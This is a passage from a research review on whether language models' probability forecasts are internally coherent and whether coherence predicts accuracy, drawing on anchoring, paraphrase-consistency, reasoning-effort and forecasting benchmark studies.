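The choice of events also affected coherence. When the researchers asked about two stocks together and added 16 events that involved both, the profit rose by 0.0024. Some increase was expected because adding events can never lower the profit, so they also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were linked. The profit was higher for the closely linked sets, by 0.0010 for events about two stocks and by 0.0021 for events about two days. Each closely linked set contained one more sum that the answers had to satisfy.

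Incoherence was also higher for distant dates. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 for a single trading day two, five or ten years later, with no steady rise over that range.

### Irrelevant remarks and anchors

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking for the forecast. Six of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, by up to a factor of about ten. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a note in which the user said that their gut feeling was around 70%. The other four mentioned having had coffee that morning, a phone battery at 70%, being scared of what the stock might do, and having savings invested in the company. The researchers do not list the effect of the seventh note, a remark about enjoying gambling, as significant.

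The gut feeling differs from the other remarks because it refers to whatever event the question asks about. In one session, the user thinks there is a 70% chance of a large fall, and in another, a 70% chance that there won't be one. A model that gives this opinion any weight will produce contradictory forecasts. Optimism might contain some information about the stock, but a coherent forecaster who used it would raise the probabilities of gains and lower those of losses by matching amounts.

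A number can cause a lot of incoherence while barely changing each answer. Suppose every answer moves a fraction a of the way towards 70%. The probabilities of the four ranges should add up to 1, but they now add up to

(1 − a) + 4 × 0.7a = 1 + 1.8a.

A bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each range makes a guaranteed profit of 0.45a. If a = 0.045, a probability of 0.20 rises only to about 0.22, but the profit is 0.02, about ten times the original average.

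Anchoring is psychologists' term for the effect of an irrelevant number on later estimates. Jhang measured it by asking the model to estimate 50 factual quantities. Before each estimate, the model saw a number that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5, and Jhang told it in the prompt that the number came from a random number generator. Jhang calculated an index that is 0 if the model ignores the number and 1 if its estimates move as much as the numbers do.

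For Qwen3-8B, a small model, the index was 0.95, so its estimates were typically more than twice as high after the high number as after the low one. For GPT-OSS-120B, the index was 0.04, a difference of about 3%. If that model's answers about stocks moved towards 70% by the same fraction, the profit would still be about 0.018. Coherence tests can therefore detect biases that are barely visible in ordinary anchoring experiments.

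The newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also showed little anchoring. This may be partly because a model that can recall a quantity can answer without using the number it is shown. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions for a formal test of anchoring. But *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Owusu and Feldman in which confident models could be unaffected by an anchor even when they were wrong, while unsure models followed it even when they were accurate. Anchoring thus seems to depend on how strongly a model favours its answer, and only indirectly on whether the answer is right.

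### Added information and grouped questions

Andrews and Sarkar also changed what the model was told and how many questions it answered at once. The table shows how these changes affected the betting profit.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Adding how many of the 60 returns fell in each range | Decrease |
| Telling the model to count the returns in each range, then use its judgment | Large increase |
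| Naming the company | Small increase |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Large increase |
| Asking about an event and its opposite together | Decrease |
| Asking about two loosely related events together | Increase |
| Asking about all 14 events together | Almost no incoherence left |

Adding the counts helped, which fits the idea that the model sometimes miscounts. Instructions to count made things worse, which is more surprising. One possible reason is that in the final step the model adjusts the result for each event separately, using its judgment, so the adjustments may not match. The same could happen with a headline, which the model has to interpret afresh in every session. A headline may also make the forecasts better informed, even as they become less coherent.

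When the model answered all 14 questions together, its answers were only about as incoherent as rounding alone would make them. In a single reply, the model can adjust later answers to fit earlier ones, as students could when related questions came one after another. Coherence of this kind is little evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

Jhang found a smaller effect of the same kind in newer models. One question described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely it was that he both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The combination cannot be more likely than either part. Asking about the statements separately raised the combination's probability, relative to that of its less likely part, by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even then, Sonnet 5.5 and the version of Flash set to reason more gave the combination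 a lower probability on average than its less likely part, as the rule requires.

The other experiments by Andrews and Sarkar used only GPT-OSS-120B and only stock returns, so the size of each effect may differ for other models and subjects. Some of the effects are hard to explain. For example, the model's forecasts for the next day were more coherent when the prompt mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two.

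### Human equivalents

People also give different answers when asked the same question again. Jhang cites several studies in which averaging one person's repeated estimates improved accuracy, an effect known as "the crowd within". In the sampling account, people's answers vary less when they consider more cases, so variation is a sign of low effort or capacity. In a model, variation depends partly on the temperature, which the user or provider chooses. A higher temperature can make a model's answers less coherent without changing what the model has learned. What it has learned may still affect the variation, since temperature has little effect when one token is far more likely than the rest.

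Two features of model answers have no human equivalent. Rounding can change a model's answer depending on which other questions the server is handling. Researchers can also read a second probability from a model's tokens, whereas they can only ask people for their probabilities or infer them from their choices.

Wording and anchors affect people too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research in which people translated negatively worded probability phrases into numbers less precisely than positively worded ones. Anchoring was first found in people, and models may have learned it from human writing. Jhang cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke the rule about combined events, compared with 58.5% of people's.

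The closest comparison for the irrelevant remarks is the distraction experiments by Sprenger and colleagues, where having to remember extra letters raised the total of people's probabilities from 262% to 272%. If a bettor sold an eighth of a ticket on each of the eight dishes, this would raise the guaranteed profit from about 0.20 to 0.215. The worst remarks raised the profit from GPT-OSS-120B's answers from about 0.002 to 0.02. The increases are similar in size, but the model's looks much larger because its answers were almost perfectly coherent to begin with. The causes probably differ, since remembering letters uses up a person's limited attention, while a sentence about coffee adds only a few words to a prompt that already contains 60 daily returns.

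## Missing knowledge and short reasoning in models

Random token choice and sensitivity to wording can make a model contradict itself even when it knows the relevant fact. But they may cause more contradictions when the model lacks that fact or reasons too briefly. If so, a model's contradictions would be a sign of missing knowledge or too little reasoning, as a person's are, even though they arise in a different way.

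### Early models and the sampling account

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half of the pairs concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The others were mostly about politics and the economy, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. For each pair, the models gave the probability of each event, of both together, of at least one, and of each without the other. Zhu and Griffiths ran every prompt five times at temperature 1, and also tested temperature 0.

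They combined the answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent judge. In earlier experiments by Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, people's answers gave an average of about zero when the sum added as many probabilities as it subtracted. The average was positive when the sum added one more than it subtracted, and about twice as large when it added two more. All four models showed the same pattern.

The sampling account attributes this to the pull towards 50%, which on average raises a sum by β/(N + 2β) for each extra probability it adds. The table gives the predicted averages for β = 1 and the results for a judge who answers 0.5 to everything.

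| Sum that should equal zero | N = 1 | N = 10 | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

On average, larger models had sums closer to zero and gave more similar answers when asked again, as the sampling account predicts for someone who considers more cases. Their answers also varied most near 0.5 and least near 0 or 1, as people's do. In the sampling account, the variance is Np(1 − p)/(N + 2β)², so with N = 10 and β = 1, the standard deviation is 0.13 when p is 0.5 and 0.06 when p is 0.05.

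Zhu and Griffiths also had a theoretical reason to apply the account to models. Under certain assumptions, a language model's prediction of the next token can take the form

P(answer | prompt) = ∫ P(answer | θ) P(θ | prompt) dθ,

where θ is the underlying probability of the event. This describes a system that considers every possible value of θ and weights each by how plausible it is given the prompt. A person in the sampling account does something similar by combining a few cases with a starting assumption that favours neither outcome. In a model, the prompt takes the place of the cases.

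The formula assumes that word order makes no difference, which is false for ordinary sentences. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge this but consider the assumption a useful approximation at the level of meaning. They also assume that the model reports θ truthfully. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument does not identify anything inside a model that corresponds to N, the number of cases.

### Why the resemblance is weak evidence

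Matching patterns do not prove a shared mechanism, as the last column of the table shows. A judge who answers 0.5 to everything produces deviations in the same proportions without considering any cases. Costello and Watts's noise model also predicts these proportions, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the AI models' answers do not favour either theory.

The models' answers vary, unlike those of a judge who always answers 0.5, but this variation has simpler explanations than sampling cases. For example, suppose random errors shift a model's answers equally on the log-odds scale, ln[p/(1 − p)]. An error of 0.2 moves 0.50 to 0.55, but moves 0.05 only to 0.06. Answers near 0.5 would then vary most, even if the model sampled no cases.

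The experiment also could not test whether the more coherent answers were more accurate, because the events had not happened yet. Larger models have usually learned more facts, so their smaller deviations could come from knowledge rather than from anything like a larger N.

Later results fit the sampling account less well. If GPT-OSS-120B imagined ten new cases each time it estimated an event with a probability of 0.4, all five runs would give the same answer only about 0.2% of the time. In the stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected, however, 95% of its answers were identical. That model could have counted the returns in the prompt instead of imagining cases. But in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), where people and models rated how likely conclusions were, one model typically gave the same rating in all 30 attempts. People often chose ratings near the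 middle of the scale, while models rarely did, although a pull towards 50% should make such ratings more common.

### Agreement between answers as a sign of knowledge

Small disturbances change a model's answer mainly when several answers are about equally likely, which may happen most often when the model lacks the fact. Variation caused by decoding noise or prompt wording would then be a sign of missing knowledge. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pattern that fits this explanation, in which correct answers tend to resemble a model's other answers to the same question more than wrong answers do.

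Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested this separately for each question on 16 models in *Is This Your Final Answer?* They collected 30 answers to each question as written and 30 with neutral sentences in front of it. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They also tested paraphrases.

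The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score unrelated to correctness would give 50%.

| Benchmark | Repeated runs | Paraphrases | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 79% | 77% | 82% |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 86% | 83% | 87% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 86% | 84% | 92% |
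| HumanEval (programming) | 81% | 78% | 85% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 64% | 63% | 72% |
| MMLU (high school statistics) | 58% | 55% | 60% |

The SimpleQA results are the most relevant to missing knowledge, because its questions require little besides knowing the fact. All three kinds of agreement separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The confidence that models stated in words was almost useless for this, at 49% to 54% across the six benchmarks.

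### Consistent mistakes and refusals

Agreement between a model's repeated answers was a poor guide to accuracy on the statistics questions, partly because models often gave the same wrong answer every time. Koriat similarly found that people's consistent answers are usually right only on questions where most people choose the right answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), errors that a model repeated across samples were as common in larger models as in smaller ones, or more common.

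The formula for the share of coherent people who know the answer shows that one model can know twice as much as another while its consistent answers are hardly more accurate. Suppose a small model knows 30% of the answers and gives a consistent wrong answer to 20% of the other questions. If it is always consistent when it knows the answer, 68% of its consistent answers are right. Suppose a larger model knows 60% of the answers but gives a consistent wrong answer to 60% of the other questions. If it is also always consistent when it knows the answer, 71% of its consistent answers are right.

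A model can also be consistent by declining to answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions without random token choice. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got only 0.9% of the SimpleQA questions right. Yet rewording changed its grade on just 4% of questions, because it nearly always declined to answer. GPT-4.1 got 38% right, and rewording changed its grade on 30%. Refusals therefore need separate treatment, as do the answers of 0.5 that people give when unsure.

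A model can answer inconsistently even when it knows the fact. Faghih and colleagues found that some models could answer up to 30% more of the questions if a correct answer to any one wording counted. They conclude that the knowledge was often present but hard to retrieve. However, more attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. A model that guesses independently on five wordings, with a 10% chance of being right each time, would be right at least once 41% of the time.

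Seven models also paraphrased each question themselves before answering, which should help if a model knows the answer but needs the right wording to recall it. Six of them answered more SimpleQA questions correctly, but the gains were only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. In five of those six, wrong answers increased more than right ones because the models declined to answer less often. Most of the inconsistency on these questions therefore probably came from missing knowledge.

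*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) provides weak evidence against the link between knowledge and consistency. It tested mostly small, older models and found that they were no more consistent across paraphrases of sentences from their training data than across paraphrases of new ones. The evidence is weak because a model may not have learned the content of every sentence in its training data.

### Coherent probabilities and correct answers

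Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current models give probabilities that fit together, using problems with known correct answers. In one problem, three sources disagree about whether a fictional textile plant will close. One of the sources is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

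0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session. He compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the one implied by its other answers. Within every model, the direct answer tended to be less accurate when the two answers differed more, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62.

The same-judgment confound explains part of this, because the direct answer counts towards both measures. If the errors in the direct and implied answers are independent and follow the same bell curve, the confound alone produces a rank correlation of about 0.37. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, it produces only about 0.17. The errors probably are correlated, because both answers depend on the same reading of the evidence, so the confound is unlikely to explain the whole result.

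Missing facts cannot explain the models' incoherence, since the prompts supplied the evidence and used invented names so that models could not answer from memory. Incoherence depended mainly on how hard the problem was. In the simplest problems that stated every number, the average gap was at most 0.055 in log-odds, or about 1.4 percentage points near 50%. In some harder problems, which described the evidence in words such as "usually" and asked about claims with several parts, the gap reached 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or about 19 points near 50%.

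This resembles the Turtle Island problems more than the general-knowledge questions. A model that works through the evidence correctly will be both accurate and coherent, as in the causal route. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. In four of the seven models, part of the incoherence remained after he accounted for the effects of wording.

### More reasoning as a counterpart of effort

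Users of reasoning models can often choose an effort level, which controls how much the model writes before it answers. If more reasoning works like considering more cases, it should improve coherence and accuracy together.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied GPT-5.4's effort level on the same prompts. The model read shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" about a line of up to 1,024 people, and had to say whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. In a second version of each problem, some statements had the form "Bob is behind Amy", which didn't change the answer.

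| Effort | Accuracy, original version | Accuracy, reworded version | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Accuracy and agreement rose together, largely because the model can disagree with itself on a yes-or-no question only when one of its two answers is wrong. At high effort, it got 0.1% of the original problems and 0.6% of the reworded ones wrong, so it could disagree with itself on at most 0.7% of pairs. The agreement score therefore adds little evidence beyond the accuracy scores.

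With 2,048 people in the line, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy from 64.5% to 94% on the original version and from 53% to 65% on the reworded one, but reduced the model's agreement with itself from 82.5% to 67%. Agreement was higher at low effort because the model was biased towards one word, giving the same reply, either yes or no, to roughly 90% of the questions.

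Faghih and colleagues also compared six sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning turned on and off. On average across four sets of factual and mathematical questions, reasoning made the models more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases of a question, although many inconsistencies remained.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error came from variation between runs and how much from consistent mistakes. On difficult science questions, larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of error due to variation in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Total error and variation between runs both fell, as they would with a larger N.

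But a longer answer doesn't necessarily reflect useful effort. Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question in which a model happened to reason for longer or shorter than usual. Accuracy was similar, but variation made up a much larger share of the error in the longer runs. A model may write more because it is stuck, just as a person may spend longer on a question they find confusing.

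This makes Potash's results on reasoning length hard to interpret. When he compared three wordings of the same question, he found no statistically significant correlation between reasoning length and incoherence (the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13). But he did not vary the effort level, so raising it could still improve coherence.

### Reasoning without the facts

More reasoning seems to help less when a model lacks the facts. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. More capable models were more accurate, but reasoning effort had no consistent effect on accuracy. The exception was GPT-5.2, whose median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 37% at high effort. They argue that extra reasoning cannot make up for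 missing knowledge.

The sampling account has a similar limit, since considering more cases doesn't help if the cases are unrealistic. A model that can search for information is in a better position. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), GPT-5.4 forecast the outcomes of 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With a simple search method, its forecasts were markedly worse at low effort. With a method that broke each question into parts, accuracy depended much less on effort. Neither this study nor the one by Hobor and colleagues measured coherence.

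An effort setting may also have little effect on what a model does. One model in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* produced exactly ten tokens per answer at both low and medium effort. An experimenter therefore has to check how much the model wrote.

### Which parts of the human account apply to models

The knowledge explanation has the most direct support, because models' answers to factual questions vary more when they are wrong. But this evidence is about repeated answers and doesn't show whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The best evidence on probabilities comes from Potash's problems, where the difficulty of the reasoning mattered but missing facts did not.

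The effort explanation has partial support, since larger reasoning budgets often improve accuracy and consistency together. A proper test would vary the budget, then measure the coherence of probabilities on some questions and accuracy on others. None of these experiments did that. The idea that models sample cases, as people might, is still based on a resemblance between models and people, and newer models give stable answers, which is evidence against it.

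When models don't know an answer, their responses are often consistent rather than scattered, because they can repeat the same mistake, decline every time or favour one word. A longer answer is also an unreliable sign of effort.

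## Whether more coherent models are more accurate

In two studies of language models that make forecasts, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. The highest correlation, 0.92, is more than twice the 0.41 that Ho and Budescu found for people. But each study covers only a few models, many of them closely related, and random errors or general capability could explain much of the link. In a third comparison, of small models that classify text, coherence separated very different models much better than similar ones.

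### Ten checks on forecasters from 2024

Paleka and colleagues built 15 forecasters from eight OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models released in 2024. Some gave a probability straight away, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers measured accuracy on 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and on 1,000 questions that a model had written from news articles. All the questions had resolved by late August 2024.

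They measured coherence by combining such questions into groups, each linked by one of ten rules. For example, a forecaster might give a bill a 60% chance of passing the lower house, and a 50% chance of passing the upper house if it does. The chance that it passes both must then be 30%. Most forecasters answered 500 groups of questions for each rule, but o1-preview answered only 50 because it was expensive to run.

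The table shows how strongly violations of each rule, measured by the logarithmic arbitrage score, correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means less coherent forecasters were less accurate. The third column shows whether a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question would satisfy the rule.

| Check | Rule | Always 0.5 | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
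| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
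| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) | Passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A)P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A)P(B given A)P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten combined | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With their other score, which measures distance from a coherent forecaster in standard deviations, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. The choice of score matters even more for individual checks. For expected evidence on the market questions, the correlation was 0.20 with one score and 0.77 with the other.

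The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 (ten checks, two scores and two sets of questions), so it probably overstates the true correlation for that check. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, which left 14 for the market questions and 12 for the news questions. With so few forecasters, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. They run from about 0.76 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.92, and from −0.12 to 0.83 for the combined figure of 0.49. For negation, the intervals are 0.10 to 0.86 on the market questions and −0.77 to 0.27 on the news questions, so the negative correlation on the news questions may be due to chance.

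These intervals are too narrow because they treat the forecasters as independent. Three of the 14 forecasters are GPT-4o, in two released versions that answer directly and one that reasons first. If the 14 provide only as much information as eight independent forecasters would, the interval around 0.92 widens to 0.61–0.99.

### Checks that an uninformed forecaster fails

A forecaster can easily satisfy most of the ten rules without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It also passes four others, and fails only the "but" check, where 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5, and the two conditional checks, where 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

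On the news questions, these three checks had the highest correlations with the Brier score, averaging 0.70, compared with 0.03 for the other seven. The difference was smaller on the market questions, where the averages were 0.63 and 0.41 and the "but" check was an exception.

This matches the general-knowledge study by Karvetski and colleagues, where coherence weighting worked better without the check on a claim and its negation. A model that moves its answers towards 0.5 when it lacks knowledge will also break the conditional rules more. If better-informed models give more confident and more accurate answers, they will do better on both scores.

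Consistency across paraphrases is also a weak check on accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between this consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions.

### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

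Andrews and Sarkar gave their 14 linked questions about a stock's next-day return to 15 models, most of them much newer than the models Paleka and colleagues tested. Average betting profit, their measure of incoherence, varied almost 100-fold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. More coherent models tended to have lower (better) Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures.

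The coherence ranking is much more certain than the accuracy ranking. Of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 models, 101 showed a statistically significant difference in profit, but only 32 showed one in Brier score. For most pairs, the study therefore cannot establish which model was more accurate.

If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.91 would run from about 0.75 to 0.97, but five come from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. The models used their providers' default reasoning settings, so they may differ in how much they reasoned as well as in what they knew.

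The Brier scores are close together because next-day returns are hard to predict. Suppose returns follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation as in the previous 60 days. A forecaster who knew only this would give the four ranges probabilities of 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%, and would average a Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' scores. One who gave each range 25% would average about 0.214, close to the least accurate model's score.

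Both imaginary forecasters are perfectly coherent. The second would tie for first on coherence but rank near the bottom on accuracy, so the correlation of 0.91 depends on few, if any, of the 15 models behaving like this. The task also resembles the Turtle Island problems more than a test of knowledge. A model that correctly counts the past returns in the prompt will be coherent and about as accurate as the best models in the study. The result may therefore not apply to elections or wars, where a forecaster has to know facts that the question does not supply.

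### Coherence and accuracy from the same answers

Andrews and Sarkar calculated profits and Brier scores from the same answers, so the same-judgment confound could explain part of the correlation. The projection result sets a minimum for its effect. Mistral Small 3.2's betting profit of 0.199 means that making its answers coherent requires changing at least one of the 14 by that much on average. The squared Euclidean distance to the nearest coherent set is at least 0.199², and the contradictions add at least

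0.199²/14 ≈ 0.003

to the Brier score. This is about 15% of the 0.019 between the best and worst scores.

The true contribution could be much larger. If eight of the answers had to change by 0.199, the contradictions would add 0.023, more than the difference between the best and worst models. The published averages do not show how many answers would have to change. But for a model with a profit of 0.02, the minimum contribution is only 0.00003, so this calculation probably matters little for the most coherent models.

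Random errors make answers both less coherent and less accurate. Suppose all 15 models knew the same things, but some added larger random errors to their answers. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.14 would raise the Brier score by 0.14², or about 0.019, and produce a betting profit of roughly 0.15 to 0.25. The most and least coherent models could therefore differ as much as they did on both measures even with the same knowledge. About 11/14 of the extra error would consist of contradictions, because a coherent set of 14 answers depends on only three numbers, the probabilities of three of the four ranges.

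In that case, coherence would still identify the more accurate model, but that model would be more accurate because its answers vary less between runs. Andrews and Sarkar ran the 14 other models only once each, so their comparison cannot separate random errors from those a model makes every time. GPT-OSS-120B's answers hardly varied between runs, but it was the most coherent model, and the others' answers may have varied more.

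Paleka and colleagues' study has a milder version of this problem, because the questions they used to measure accuracy also appear in the coherence checks, though alongside new questions made from them. Contradictions also seem to account for only a small part of the error in recent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, projection removed every contradiction between GPT-5.1's forecasts but lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%.

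### Excluded forecasters and knowledge cutoffs

Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to every question, because including them would have unfairly strengthened the correlation. This was a cautious choice for the forecasters they had, but the rule would also remove any model that was coherent and badly wrong, which is the case where coherence misleads most. Researchers also can't apply the rule until they know the outcomes, so someone who uses coherence to judge forecasts for 2028 cannot tell which models to leave out.

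Models also differ in their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data end. Paleka and colleagues used only events after every model's cutoff, but a model whose data end in April 2024 still has more recent information about the lead-up to an event in July than one whose data end in October 2023. They warn that a stronger model can therefore have a worse Brier score than a weaker one. Differences in cutoff weaken the correlation between coherence and accuracy if they are unrelated to coherence, but strengthen it if newer models are also more coherent.

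In the stock study, several models have training cutoffs after the dates they had to forecast, so they could have learned the outcomes in training. Andrews and Sarkar note that a model that had memorized every outcome would have no incoherence. It would also have a Brier score near zero, so it would look like strong evidence that coherent models forecast better. Widespread memorization is unlikely, because even the best model's score was only slightly better than the 0.205 from a simple bell curve. But a few remembered outcomes could still affect the ranking, since many of the differences between models are tiny.

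*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes many ways information about outcomes can leak into such tests. It also warns that good test results may not carry over to real forecasting. Both problems affect the accuracy scores researchers use to judge whether coherence indicates accuracy.

### General capability as a common cause

More capable models may be better at both arithmetic and forecasting, so coherence could correlate with accuracy because both reflect general capability. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of their result. For comparison, they correlated their forecasters' Brier scores with the models' error rates on the college questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The correlation was 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The correlations with their coherence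 measure were slightly stronger, at 0.62 and 0.49.

If MMLU captured everything that links coherence to accuracy, the correlation between coherence and accuracy would equal the product of their correlations with MMLU error. On the market questions, this product cannot exceed 0.55, even if coherence and MMLU scores are perfectly correlated. The actual correlation is 0.62, which suggests that coherence contains some information that MMLU does not. But with 14 forecasters, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.07.

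MMLU is also an imperfect measure of capability, especially for these forecasters. Two of them can use the same model but differ in whether they reason before answering, and Paleka and colleagues could only approximately match forecasters to published MMLU scores. A better measure of capability would probably correlate more strongly with accuracy and leave less of the variation in accuracy for coherence to explain.

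The correlation between the forecasters' incoherence and their Brier score on the market questions is 0.62. If incoherence had a correlation of 0.8 with MMLU error, that figure would fall to about 0.36 among forecasters with the same MMLU score. Paleka and colleagues do not report the correlation between coherence and MMLU scores, so the actual figure is unknown.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested a larger group of models on questions about the future of a simulated world, so they could not have memorized the answers. Across about 30 models, the rank correlation between Brier scores on these questions and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability, was 0.48. The correlation with Brier scores on part of ForecastBench, a benchmark of real forecasting questions, was 0.43. Scores on the simulated questions were thus about as closely correlated with scores on real questions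 as with general capability, so a coherence test is unlikely to predict accuracy on every kind of question with a correlation near 0.9.

Capability does not fully explain coherence either. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, ahead of newer and more capable models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two similar models

People choosing a model usually compare a few similar ones. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) provides enough data to test whether coherence helps with that choice. It compared 21 small, openly released models that answer questions about a text, such as whether a customer's message asks for a refund. The models return a probability for every possible answer instead of writing a number. Each gave identical answers when Feng repeated a request, so random token choice cannot explain their contradictions.

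The coherence score is based on how often a model's answers satisfied 50 rules to within 5 percentage points, so higher is better. The rules include the rules of probability and rules that require an answer to stay the same when the wording or the other questions in the request change. Across the 21 models, the coherence score had a rank correlation of 0.64 with accuracy and −0.69 with the Brier score.

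Feng attributes most of the link between coherence and accuracy to differences between families of models. Fourteen of the 21 models are decoders, which continue a text one token at a time. Every decoder was more accurate than all seven non-decoders, and most were also more coherent. The table uses Feng's scores to show how often the more coherent of two models was also more accurate.

| Models compared | Pairs | More coherent model was more accurate |
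|---|---|---|
| A decoder and another type | 98 | 90% |
| Two decoders | 91 | 59% |
| Two models of other types | 21 | 48% |

Among the decoders, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was only 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.32 to 0.71. The three most accurate models ranked 7th, 10th and 15th on coherence. Part of the reason is that nearly all the decoders were about equally accurate, scoring between 82.4% and 89.2%. Coherence would also be a weak guide for a user choosing between models with such similar accuracy.

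Coherence correlated more strongly with accuracy on the 17 rules that test whether probabilities for different events fit together, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across all 21 models and 0.58 among the decoders. The other rules are easier to satisfy without knowledge. Feng also scored an artificial model that ignores the text and gives every answer the same probability. Its overall coherence score was 89.4, higher than any real model's, but its accuracy was only 39.8%, the same as guessing. On the 17 rules, it scored 47.1, lower than seven of the real models. As with the forecasters of 2024, coherence was a better guide to accuracy on tests that an uninformed model would fail.

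Comparisons between closely related models had mixed results. A 4-billion-parameter version of one model was both more coherent and more accurate than its 2-billion-parameter version. Additional training raised another model's coherence from 56.5 to 63.9 but barely changed its accuracy, which went from 70.8% to 71.0%. Of two models that had learned from the same larger model, the smaller was more coherent (69.6 against 64.1) but much less accurate (55.8% against 82.3%).

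Forecasting models can also become more coherent on some checks and less coherent on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to forecast, then ran the ten checks by Paleka and colleagues. Overall, violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage score and by 4% on the other score. They fell by 75% on the "and" check but rose on the negation check. Testing only negation would have made the model look less coherent after training, although its violations fell overall.

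*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found no link between coherence and calibration, which is one part of accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Common methods that improved calibration left violations of the rules of probability unchanged. Models that seemed well calibrated still gave a logically easier question less confidence than a harder one 31% of the time.

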